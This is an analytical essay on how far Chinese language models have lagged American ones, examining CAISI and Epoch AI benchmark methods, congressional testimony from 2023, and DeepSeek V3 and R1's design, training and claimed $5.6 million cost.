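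The rest of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of CAISI's nine benchmarks (FrontierScience and all three in mathematics) and came within a point of it on GPQA-Diamond. But the mathematics tests barely distinguished the models, which all scored above 90%. V4 Pro fell far behind on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, none of which DeepSeek's report had included.

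One explanation is that DeepSeek had tuned its model to well-known tests. A developer can do this deliberately, by training the model on similar questions, or by accident, when the test questions appear in its training text. PortBench and the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2 are held-out benchmarks, whose questions are not public, so tuning a model to them is much harder.

Another explanation is that V4 Pro was weaker at the skills those tests require, such as long programming tasks and unfamiliar puzzles. CTF-Archive is some evidence for this, because V4 Pro did badly on it even though CAISI later described it as a public benchmark. However, CAISI had estimated that score from only some of the tasks. Both explanations may well be true. Either way, the public tests in DeepSeek's report made V4 Pro look closer to the frontier than it was on other work.

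Some readers were suspicious of CAISI's choice of benchmarks. In a Hacker News thread started by enraged_camel, one commenter said the results could mean that DeepSeek does well on public tests and less well on unseen ones. The commenter also offered a less charitable reading, that "US models do best on benchmarks that only the US government can run".

The complaint fits PortBench, which CAISI built and had not yet described in full. It fits the other two less well, since CTF-Archive is public and ARC-AGI-2 belongs to a separate organisation, the ARC Prize Foundation. CAISI had also committed to its benchmarks in advance and said that it did not choose them according to the results. If so, it could not have dropped a test because V4 Pro did well on it.

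However, committing in advance does not show that the original choice was neutral. CAISI weighted each field equally, and ARC-AGI-2 was the only one of the nine benchmarks that tested abstract reasoning, so it may have counted for about as much as the three mathematics tests together. Someone who cared more about mathematics could reasonably give those tests more weight and find a shorter lag. By July, CAISI's benchmarks no longer included a test of abstract reasoning.

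Epoch's index, which is compiled outside the government, is the best evidence against the critics. It uses more benchmarks than CAISI, some of them different, and scores V4 Pro at 149.2 and GPT-5 at 150. CAISI's private tests are therefore probably not why its evaluation put V4 Pro level with GPT-5.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins many benchmarks

Models released years apart are hard to compare because they rarely take the same tests. New models get nearly everything right on old benchmarks, and old models get nearly everything wrong on new ones. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) compared such models indirectly, through other models that had taken some of the same tests. If models A and B have both taken one test, and B and C have both taken another, then B links A to C. They joined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks this way.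 The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) grew out of that work and now combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

The formula is close to CAISI's:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability (its ECI), and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The score is the model's result on a whole benchmark, whereas CAISI uses individual tasks. The extra symbol, α (alpha), is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks with the same difficulty. As a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 39% to 59% on WeirdML but from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

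Epoch estimates every C, D and α together from the test scores alone. It leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% contain little information. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Those two numbers are arbitrary, and the distance between points is somewhat arbitrary too. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. This is a good reason to prefer months, because an evaluator needs only the order of the models to match a Chinese model with an earlier American one. Stretching the top half of the scale would change every score gap there, but each Chinese model would still match the same American one.

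A bigger difficulty is that one number cannot capture models' different strengths. Ho and colleagues, who acknowledge this, found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on SWE-Bench Verified but worse on GeoBench, which involves images as well as text. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* therefore recalculates the index for single fields, such as mathematics or software. Lags can also differ by field. Overall, CAISI matched GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, with an American model six months older, but in cybersecurity it matched GLM-5.2 with one only four months older.

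### Four months or seven?

In May 2026 Epoch AI used the ECI to compare open-weight models with closed ones rather than to compare countries, though the best open-weight models in its data were Chinese. Since January, the best open model had trailed the best closed model by an average of 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch reported a time lag of four months.

Dividing 8 points by the trend of 14 points a year gives a gap of about seven months. Epoch calculated the gap differently, though neither calculation is mistaken. For each day in the period, it took the best open model available and found the last date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. It then averaged the lags between the two dates.

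Part of the difference comes from the word "significantly". ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated the index many times on random resamples of its data. It counted an open model as caught up if that model beat the closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations, which is a lenient test. When Epoch required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the lag rose to six months.

Epoch also starts counting later than CAISI does. Suppose an American company releases a model in August and nobody beats it until November. If a Chinese company matches the August model the next April, counting from its release date gives a gap of eight months. Epoch would count from November, when a better model came out, and get five.

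Matching has its own weakness, because the frontier moves in jumps and a small difference in score can change the measured gap by months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out four days apart in April 2026. In Epoch's September data, Kimi scores 151.0 and V4 Pro 149.2, a difference well within the margin of error. The first American model to pass V4 Pro's score was GPT-5, which scores 150 and came out in August 2025. The first to pass Kimi's was Gemini 3 Pro, in November. By strict matching, V4 Pro was about eight and a half months behind at release and Kimi only five.

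Reading the dates off Epoch's trend line instead puts V4 Pro about nine months behind and Kimi just under eight. This seems more sensible for two models of such similar ability, but the method assumes that progress is steady and that the points on the scale are evenly spaced. CAISI's figure of 8 months also measured the lag of only one company's model, V4 Pro, which was not the best Chinese model of that week on Epoch's scale.

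### What does a percentage gap on a leaderboard measure?

Some leaderboards rank models by users' votes. On Arena, the best known, a user typically sees two models' answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings like Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. The mathematics is much the same as CAISI's, except that models compete against each other instead of against tasks.

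Suppose the best American model has a rating of 1500 and the best Chinese model 1350. On the usual Elo scale, where 400 points means odds of ten to one, users should prefer the American model about 70% of the time. The Chinese model's rating is 10% lower, but that percentage depends on where the scale's zero is set, which is arbitrary. If the site added 1,000 points to every rating, the gap would shrink to 6%, although users would still prefer the American model 70% of the time. A rating that is 10% lower therefore does not mean that a model is 10% less capable, and the percentage cannot be converted directly into months.

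An evaluator can get a time lag from a leaderboard by finding an earlier American model with the same rating. That gives a lag in what users like, which can differ a lot from the lag in what models can do. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the best American models in Arena's ranking for front-end coding, the visible part of websites and apps. A week later, the British and American institutes tested it on a simulated attack on a company's network. Kimi K3 got through 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the strongest American models got through 28.5, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

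### Other choices that change the answer

Even release dates can be ambiguous. Epoch lists OpenAI's o3 as published on 20 December 2024 and released on 16 April 2025. A rival that matched o3 would look almost four months further behind if the evaluator counted from December. A laboratory may also finish a model well before announcing it, but outsiders seldom know when. CAISI's V4 Pro comparison covers only publicly released models. Epoch warns that its own estimate may be too low, partly because closed laboratories do not always release their best models. How much this affects China's measured lag depends on whether Chinese laboratories hold models back for as long.

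Scores also depend on the budget for running a model, because reasoning models tend to do better when they can write more tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. CAISI capped V4 Pro at the equivalent of 500,000 tokens on SWE-Bench Verified and measured a score of 74%. DeepSeek had reported 80.6%, according to a summary of the release in the newsletter *Model Drop*. CAISI thinks its lower scores on this benchmark probably come from differences in prompts, token budgets and the software that lets a model use tools. The discrepancy is about as large as GPT-5.5's lead over V4 Pro on the same test, so comparing DeepSeek's figure with CAISI's figure for GPT-5.5 would eliminate that lead.

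CAISI gave all models the same token budget, but token prices vary widely between companies. In UK AISI's simulated network attack, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so the same money would buy about 70 runs of V4 Pro for each run of Opus. The extra runs might not help if V4 Pro always got stuck at the same step. V4 Pro's price advantage was much smaller against GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap American model of similar ability. On seven benchmarks, CAISI found that V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper than it to 41% more expensive.

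Small differences in the set-up can also change scores. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, the model's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that the developer recommended. CAISI also switched off some of the American models' safeguards, since a model that refuses a hacking task will fail it. UK AISI thought it had probably underestimated open-weight models slightly, because it had not tried to maximise their performance. It also found that V4 Pro's lag depended on the length of the task. On short hacking tasks, V4 Pro matched a model released five months earlier, but on the long network attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the best American model at hacking even when it was new.

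The size of the gap may also depend on the language of the test. Ding's comparison for senators in 2023 used Chinese prompts, but none of the nine benchmarks in CAISI's table tests Chinese. DeepSeek's report covered both SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions in English, and a Chinese equivalent. On a version of the English test, V4 Pro scored 57.9 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 75.6, which *Model Drop* called the biggest gap to a current frontier model. A model's knowledge of facts depends heavily on its training text, so a Chinese model may be further behind on English trivia than on Chinese trivia. For someone in China who uses V4 Pro in Chinese, the lag may therefore be shorter than the one measured in English.

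## How far behind were Chinese models when the witnesses spoke?

When Ding testified on 19 September 2023, the best Chinese model in Epoch's data scored slightly below a model that OpenAI had released 20 months earlier. The witnesses who told Congress that the United States was ahead were right. But Chinese developers matched GPT-4, the best model in the world when Ding testified, less than eight months later. A witness could have estimated China's lag at the time, but could only have guessed how soon Chinese developers would match GPT-4.

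### What the survey of 26 models could show

Ding and Xiao believed theirs was the first detailed English-language study of large Chinese models. They chose 26 from 2020 to 2022, favouring those with the most parameters and training compute. They read what the developers had published and interviewed researchers at leading laboratories. They judged the models "not far behind" based on size and on scores in Western tests.

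Ding and Xiao had few ways to check those scores. In January 2023 they found only four models or platforms that the public could use, and two of the four screened applicants. Many of the results they listed also compare one Chinese model with another. For example, Yuan 1.0 beat PanGu-α and Baidu's ERNIE 3.0. That suggests Chinese models were improving, but it is weak evidence of how they compared with GPT-3. The survey includes GLM-130B, which may well have matched GPT-3, but Ding and Xiao gave no test results for it.

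### How long did it take to match GPT-3?

OpenAI published GPT-3 on 28 May 2020. Eleven months later, Huawei and its partners announced PanGu-α, which had more parameters. But *PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) did not test the model against GPT-3. The researchers ran their main tests, all in Chinese, on two much smaller versions with 2.6 billion and 13 billion parameters. For the full model, they reported how well it predicted text and printed samples of its poems, summaries and dialogue. Its predictions were still improving when training stopped, so they called it "under-trained". PanGu-α is good evidence that Huawei could train a very large model on its own chips, but not that the model was as good as GPT-3.

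Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI trained GLM-130B on 768 Nvidia chips between 6 May and 3 July 2022. *GLM-130B* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) compares the model directly with GPT-3 in English. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, the model scored 44.8%, according to Tsinghua University, about 0.9 points more than GPT-3. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, it led by 5 points.

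The developers ran these tests themselves, and the margin on MMLU is small. The lead on LAMBADA seems to come from a design that lets the model read text in both directions, since a version without it only equalled GPT-3. But the developers released the weights, so other researchers could check the results. The developers also reported that two Western attempts at an open equivalent of GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B and the international project BLOOM-176B, had not surpassed GPT-3. This suggests that in mid-2022 a Chinese university was about two years behind OpenAI but possibly ahead of Meta.

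Chinese developers took 25 months to match GPT-3, counting to the end of GLM-130B's training. In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, a June 2023 interview in the magazine *Asterisk*, Ding put the lag at "about one and a half to two years" but did not name the models. The shorter figure would mean that Chinese models caught up with GPT-3 in late 2021, when Inspur released Yuan 1.0 and Baidu released ERNIE 3.0 Titan. Both used about as much training compute as GPT-3, so the estimate is plausible, but equal compute is weaker evidence than a direct comparison.

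By the time GLM-130B matched GPT-3, OpenAI had already released InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 improved using people's ratings of its answers, in January 2022. Ding told *Asterisk* that this method, and not just greater size, separated ChatGPT from GPT-3, and that none of the 26 Chinese models had anything like it. He admitted that he might have missed something, because the survey stopped in 2022.

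### How long did it take to match GPT-3.5 and GPT-4?

Epoch AI's capability index puts later models on a common scale. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, scores 118.6. The first Chinese model to come close was Yi-34B, released by Kai-Fu Lee's company in November 2023, which scores 117.5. Both scores have error ranges of about 20 points, so the one-point difference means very little.

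Yi-34B's lag behind GPT-3.5 depends on which version of GPT-3.5 is used. Epoch's scores date GPT-3.5 to March 2022, about 20 months before Yi-34B. The lag is about a year if measured from the later version, which OpenAI released in November 2022, the same month as ChatGPT.

Yi was better than Hannas and Chang suggested that December, when they called it "a rebadged version" of Meta's LLaMA architecture. Yi-34B outscored Llama 2-70B, Meta's best model at the time, which scored 113.6 and had about twice as many parameters.

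GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023 and scores 125.8. The first Chinese model at that level was DeepSeek-V2, which came out on 7 May 2024 and scores 125.5. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B followed a month later with 125.3. These scores are uncertain too, but a fluke is less likely because two companies reached the same level within a month.

| American model | First credible Chinese match | Lag | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
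| GPT-3, May 2020 | GLM-130B, July 2022 | 25 months | The developers' own tests, with open weights |
| GPT-3.5, March 2022 | Yi-34B, November 2023 | About 20 months (about a year from the November 2022 version) | Epoch AI's index |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | 14 months | Epoch AI's index |

The lag shrank each time, but three cases are weak evidence of a trend, and the first relies on different evidence from the others. An earlier match is also possible, because Epoch's data has no score for Baidu's Ernie Bot, or for Baidu's Ernie 4.0 and Zhipu's GLM-4, which both came out before DeepSeek-V2. Ding told *Asterisk* that Ernie Bot fell short on many benchmarks, and in an undated talk for the National Committee on US-China Relations he described "a significant gap" between it and ChatGPT. He gave no figures either time.

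### Why Epoch's average of seven months says little about 2023

Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 had been American, and that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average. The lag ranged from four to 14 months. The longest lag was between GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V2, and it ended in May 2024.

The lag was 14 months, but the score gap that day was small. The best American model, an updated version of GPT-4 Turbo from the previous month, scores 127.3, less than two points above DeepSeek-V2. American models had barely improved on this scale since GPT-4, so the time lag kept growing even as Chinese models got closer in capability.

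The average is weak evidence that witnesses exaggerated the gap in 2023, partly because most of the data, which runs to December 2025, describes later models.

The method also cannot show a long lag in 2023. As in its comparison of open and closed models, Epoch measures the lag by looking back to the last date when the leader was no better. The data for American and Chinese models starts in January 2023, and Epoch drops the first American model, Meta's LLaMA-65B, because it was probably not at the frontier. The American line therefore begins with GPT-4, which was six months old when Ding testified, so the longest lag the method could show that day was six months.

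Epoch AI has also scored some models from before 2023, which allows a longer comparison. The best Chinese model in the data on 19 September was Baichuan2-13B, from the start-up Baichuan, with a score of 100.3. InstructGPT, from January 2022, scores 104.6, and GLaM, which Google described in December 2021 but did not release, scores 109.0. This puts the lag at 20 or 21 months, depending on which of the two is used.

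That estimate is rough because Baichuan2-13B's error range is 34 points wide. It was also a small model that anyone could download, and Ernie Bot may have been better. Outsiders had only just gained access to Ernie Bot, because Chinese regulators held back the first eight approved chatbots until August 2023, according to MERICS's *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble*.

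The score gap between GPT-4 and the best Chinese model also shrank quickly, falling from about 25 points to 14 and then to 8 between September and November. Alibaba's Qwen-14B appears in the data nine days after Ding's testimony, with a score of 112.0, and Yi-34B followed in November. Some of the drop probably came from companies releasing larger models rather than from sudden progress in research.

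### The problem of dating a gap that is still open

In September 2023, six months after GPT-4's release, no Chinese model was known to have matched it. The lag behind GPT-4 would therefore be at least six months, but estimating how much longer it would last required other evidence.

Witnesses could extrapolate from only one completed case, GPT-3, which Chinese developers had taken between 18 and 25 months to match. At the same pace, they would match GPT-4 between September 2024 and April 2025. DeepSeek matched it in May 2024, four months before that range began.

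There were decent reasons to expect a longer wait. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took nearly 70 times as much compute as training GPT-3. Chinese laboratories also faced export controls that had not existed when they were catching up with GPT-3. And if Ding was right about InstructGPT, they still had to learn a method that was hard to pick up from published papers.

There were also reasons to expect a shorter lag. Ding had told *Asterisk* that Chinese laboratories put money and talent into a project like GPT-3 only after others had shown that it would work. ChatGPT had since shown everyone that such models worked, and newcomers could start from the design of Meta's open models. The number of approved Chinese models later grew from eight to 117, and Alibaba alone put billions of dollars into at least five start-ups, as MERICS reported. A witness could have foreseen some of this in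 September 2023, but nobody could have known which set of reasons would matter more.

### What could a witness have defended at the time?

The best-supported answer in September 2023 was that Chinese models were one and a half to two years behind, and that nobody knew when one would match GPT-4. The record with GPT-3 and the later comparison with InstructGPT both support the estimate of the lag. Epoch's index did not exist yet, but people could download Baichuan's model and test it.

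Ding had given almost exactly this estimate to *Asterisk* three months earlier. When the interviewer suggested that Chinese models were "maybe a year behind", Ding agreed, then gave the longer figure for GPT-3. That figure would have been more informative to senators than his phrase "years, not months", because it had a range and came from a comparison others could repeat.

The upper end of the estimate in *Foreign Affairs*, "at least two or three years", is harder to defend. Three years before the article came out, the best American language model was GPT-3. GLM-130B had matched it by July 2022, so a lag of three years would mean Chinese developers had made no progress in the following 11 months.

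The gap had narrowed by the following winter, so statements from then need a different standard. Hannas and Chang's claim in December that "the rapid follower is following rapidly" fairly described that autumn. Alexandr Wang's remark in February 2024 that China had "very meaningfully caught up" went too far if he meant the best models. GPT-4 was 11 months old by then, and Yi-34B was still 8 points below it. His narrower claim, that Yi was the best open model of its size, is better supported. On Epoch AI's index, Yi-34B scores about 15 points more than Falcon-40B, an open model of similar size from the United Arab Emirates.

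## What did DeepSeek-V3 and R1 show?

DeepSeek-V3 and R1 showed that a Chinese laboratory could match American models that were four to six months old. R1 was a reasoning model, a type that OpenAI had introduced only in September 2024. By January 2025, "years, not months" no longer described China's lag in language models. The releases are weaker evidence about cost, because the widely quoted figure of about $5.6 million covers one training run of V3 at an assumed GPU rental price.

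DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou and grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer. It released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. V3 is a conventional language model like OpenAI's GPT-4o, and R1 is a reasoning model built on the same base model.

### How V3 saved computation

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token it processes. This design is called a mixture of experts. Most of V3's layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and a router picks the eight that best suit each token. One further expert in each of these layers processes every token. The amount of computation depends on the parameters each token passes through, so V3 can store a lot of knowledge and still need fairly little computation to run. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has the ordinary "dense" design, in which every token passes through all the parameters, so it uses 11 times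 as many per token as V3.

Other companies had already built mixtures of experts. The router often favours a few experts, which overloads some chips and leaves others idle. Developers usually penalise imbalance during training, but a large penalty makes the model worse. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes another solution. DeepSeek's engineers gave each expert a small handicap or bonus in the router's selection and adjusted it after every training step, lowering it if the expert was overloaded and raising it if the expert was underused.

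V3 also saves memory. For each earlier token in a conversation, a language model normally stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each of its attention heads (the parts that work out which earlier words matter to the current one). V3 has 128 heads with 128 numbers in each list, so it would normally store 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. Instead, it stores a compressed version with 576 numbers, about 57 times fewer, and rebuilds what it needs from that. The saving over competing models was smaller, since many of them already shared keys and values between heads.

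The third saving came from low-precision arithmetic. Developers usually train large models with 16-bit numbers, but V3 does most of its multiplication with 8-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. An 8-bit number can take at most 256 values, so scaling a group to fit one unusually large number can cause large rounding errors in the rest. DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups so that each outlier affected fewer of them, and added up the results at higher precision. In trials on smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit numbers.

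DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia had made for China to comply with the 2022 export rules. The main run took less than two months. Training used 2.788 million chip-hours in total, including the later stages.

Nobody outside DeepSeek has audited that number, but it is plausible. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for V3. Dividing that by the chip-hours of the main run gives about 3.4 × 10^14 operations a second for each chip. This is around a third of the chip's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, a level that well-run training often reaches.

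### V3 against GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

DeepSeek compared V3 with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table gives selected results, in per cent.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 72.6 | 78.0 | 75.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.9 | 65.0 | 59.1 |
| SimpleQA (short facts, in English) | 38.2 | 28.4 | 24.9 |
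| Chinese SimpleQA | 59.3 | 51.3 | 64.8 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 38.8 | 50.8 | 42.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming puzzles) | 33.4 | 36.3 | 40.5 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3 | 16.0 | 39.2 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 74.6 | 78.3 | 90.2 |

V3 did best in mathematics and programming puzzles, but worse than Claude in science and practical software work. Its lead in mathematics came partly from R1. DeepSeek had an internal version of R1 when it was finishing V3, and used it to write worked solutions for V3 to learn from. When DeepSeek trained an older model this way, the model's MATH-500 score rose from 74.6 to 83.2, but its answers became about twice as long.

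DeepSeek ran these tests itself, and the version of GPT-4o it used was seven months old. The version's age probably made little difference, because GPT-4o's score on Epoch AI's capability index rose by less than a point between May and November. V3 scores 133.1 on the index, above GPT-4o (128.8) and between the June and October versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.0 and 134.3). The error ranges are several points wide, so it is fair to say that V3 was about as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

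### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek first built an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to V3's base model. In reinforcement learning, a model makes repeated attempts at a task, and the training software reinforces those that earn rewards. The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes training on questions in mathematics, programming, science and logic whose answers a computer could check. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, with a separate reward for laying out the reasoning and answer properly. The model saw no human-written solutions at this stage. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* explained that this kind of training suits mathematics and code because answers can be checked, whereas people disagree about what makes a chatbot's reply good.

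The software needs to know whether an attempt was better than expected, because a correct answer to an easy question teaches little. The usual method trains a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to predict the reward. DeepSeek instead had the model attempt each question 16 times and compared the attempts with one another, using

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here A is the advantage, r is one attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group's rewards. If four of the 16 attempts are correct, and we ignore the reward for layout, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about +1.7, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.43, or about −0.6. The software makes the tokens in the correct attempts more probable and those in the wrong ones less probable, with limits on how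 much the model can change at once.

If 12 attempts had been correct, each would have earned only +0.6, and each of the four failures −1.7. Rare successes and rare failures therefore affect training most. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, their results don't differ, so the model learns nothing from the question. DeepSeek found that the older method, when carefully tuned, came close to group scoring on a mathematics test, so group scoring's main advantage was needing less memory and computation.

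R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times more common. DeepSeek had not taught the model to go back over its work, but attempts in which it did so were more often correct and were therefore rewarded more often.

Reinforcement learning seems to have drawn out reasoning abilities that R1-Zero's strong base model, V3-Base, already partly had. That base model had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code. By DeepSeek's account, its training data also included many web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, which is relevant to later accusations that the company copied American work. The same method failed on DeepSeek's smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which tended to repeat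 themselves as their answers got longer.

DeepSeek also ran the method on a small Alibaba mathematics model from August 2024, before OpenAI had released any reasoning model whose output could have ended up in the training text. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for the version Alibaba had trained to follow instructions. This is decent evidence that the method works without examples from o1, although the score was far below R1-Zero's.

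R1-Zero was awkward to use because it mixed Chinese and English and its reasoning was hard to read. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained it on several thousand examples of readable reasoning. It then used reinforcement learning, followed by training on about 800,000 further examples, a quarter of them on tasks such as writing and translation, and a final round of reinforcement learning. These stages made R1 much more useful as an assistant but only slightly better at math. R1 scored 83.3% on a test of following instructions, compared with 46.6% for R1-Zero, but it gained only two points on the AIME 2024 math test and did worse than R1-Zero on GPQA-Diamond.

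### How far behind o1 was R1?

DeepSeek compared R1 with two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o1-mini and the full o1. OpenAI released o1-mini, a smaller model, alongside o1-preview in September 2024, and the full o1 that December. The o1 figures are OpenAI's own, because DeepSeek had trouble accessing the model from mainland China. All scores are percentages except the Codeforces ratings.

| Benchmark | V3 | o1-mini | o1 | R1 |
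|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2 | 63.6 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 | 90.2 | 90.0 | 96.4 | 97.3 |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | 1134 | 1820 | 2061 | 2029 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 59.1 | 60.0 | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 42.0 | 41.6 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 49.6 | 32.9 | 61.7 | 53.3 |
| SimpleQA | 24.9 | 7.0 | 47.0 | 30.1 |

R1 clearly beat o1-mini and roughly tied with o1 in mathematics, but it was behind o1 in science, code editing and factual knowledge. The tie in mathematics may partly reflect leaked test questions. DeepSeek removed training text that shared long strings of words with the tests, but acknowledged that this would not catch paraphrases. On the AIME 2025 mathematics exam, which took place after R1's release, R1 scored 75% and o1 80%, a difference of only one or two questions.

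Release dates alone give two very different lags. R1 came out a little over four months after o1-preview, which OpenAI released on 12 September 2024. But it came out only 34 days after the version of o1 that DeepSeek used for comparison, or 46 days after OpenAI first offered o1 in ChatGPT. Someone who believes R1 matched o1 can therefore say that China was five or six weeks behind.

Epoch AI's index does not support the shorter figure. R1 scores 139.7 on it, above o1-preview (135.8) but below o1 (142.7), and the 90% error ranges for R1 and o1 do not quite overlap. R1 therefore matched o1-preview, released in September, but not o1, released in December. If American progress was steady between those two releases, R1 was about two and a half months behind at launch.

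The index also shows how long Chinese developers took to reach each American model's score.

| American model | Score | First Chinese model to reach it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 128.8 | Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, September 2024 | 4 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 130.0 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 6 months |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | 135.8 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months |
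| o1, December 2024 | 142.7 | Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking, July 2025 | 7 months |

An update to R1 in May 2025 came within a point of o1, and counting that as a match would cut the lag in the last row to a little over five months. Either way, the best-supported answer is that R1 was about four months behind OpenAI's first reasoning model and had not quite caught up with its second.

A Chinese model had already reached GPT-4o's level in September 2024, three months before V3 (first row), but few people outside the field noticed.

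### Why did R1 cause more surprise than V3?

V3 was an excellent model of a familiar kind. Developers in several countries had been building rivals to GPT-4 for nearly two years, and Meta and others had published much of what they learned. OpenAI's o1-preview was a new kind of model, and OpenAI had not explained how it trained the model, so a laboratory that wanted to match it had to work out much of the method itself.

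R1 is consistent with Jeffrey Ding's argument that Chinese laboratories relied on Western ones to introduce new paradigms, because an American company introduced the paradigm R1 follows. But a Chinese company matched it in four months, compared with 25 months for GPT-3 and 14 months for GPT-4.

DeepSeek was also unusually open. OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning, while *Assembly of Experts* (2025), a paper on combining DeepSeek's models, credits R1 as the first reasoning model to show its reasoning in full. Anyone could download R1, and its method was simple enough for other laboratories to try. The AI researcher Huan Sun called R1 "quite influential" in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. DeepSeek later submitted the work to outside reviewers, and *Nature* published it on 17 September 2025 as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning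 in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, by Guo, Yang and colleagues. Science News described such review as rare for an AI company.

DeepSeek's speed may reflect how new reasoning models were more than its own ability. Even OpenAI had had little time to scale up the training, so a follower could catch up cheaply. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued this in a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He considered V3 the more important innovation and expected companies with more chips to regain the advantage once everyone spent more on reinforcement learning. R1's training cost supports his claim that a follower could catch up cheaply. The seven months that Chinese developers then took to reach o1's score are consistent with his prediction about chips, but a single interval is weak evidence.

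### What the $5.6 million covered

On 27 January 2025, a week after R1's release, Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%. The drop erased nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. Many investors had concluded that developers would need far fewer chips than expected. They quoted a cost of roughly $5.6 million, which was for V3 and had been public for a month.

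DeepSeek estimated V3's training cost by multiplying the chip-hours used by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It did not publish R1's additional cost, calculated at the same price, until the *Nature* version of the R1 paper appeared in September.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: training on longer documents | 119,000 | $238,000 |
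| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

R1 therefore cost about $294,000 on top of V3, or about $5.9 million in all. That total is only what someone who already knew exactly what to do would have to pay to rent the chips.

DeepSeek stated that the V3 figure excludes earlier research and test runs. To test two of V3's design choices, for example, its engineers trained four versions of a 229-billion-parameter model on more than half a trillion tokens each. Judging by active parameters and tokens, those four runs needed about 8% as much arithmetic as V3, and they are only some of the experiments DeepSeek chose to publish. For R1, the company also describes trials on smaller models and two training methods that it abandoned. The total also leaves out salaries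 and the cost of running the models for users.

A rental price also leaves out a company's upfront costs. At about $30,000 per chip, V3's 2,048 chips would cost about $61 million to buy, before the rest of the data centre. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had spent well over $500 million on chips over the years, and put the full cost of their servers above $1 billion. SemiAnalysis relied partly on its own industry sources, so outsiders cannot easily check the estimate. *Nature*'s reviewers did not settle the question of cost either. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a researcher's response to the *Nature* article, disputes the article's claims about cost-efficiency and calls for independent audits.

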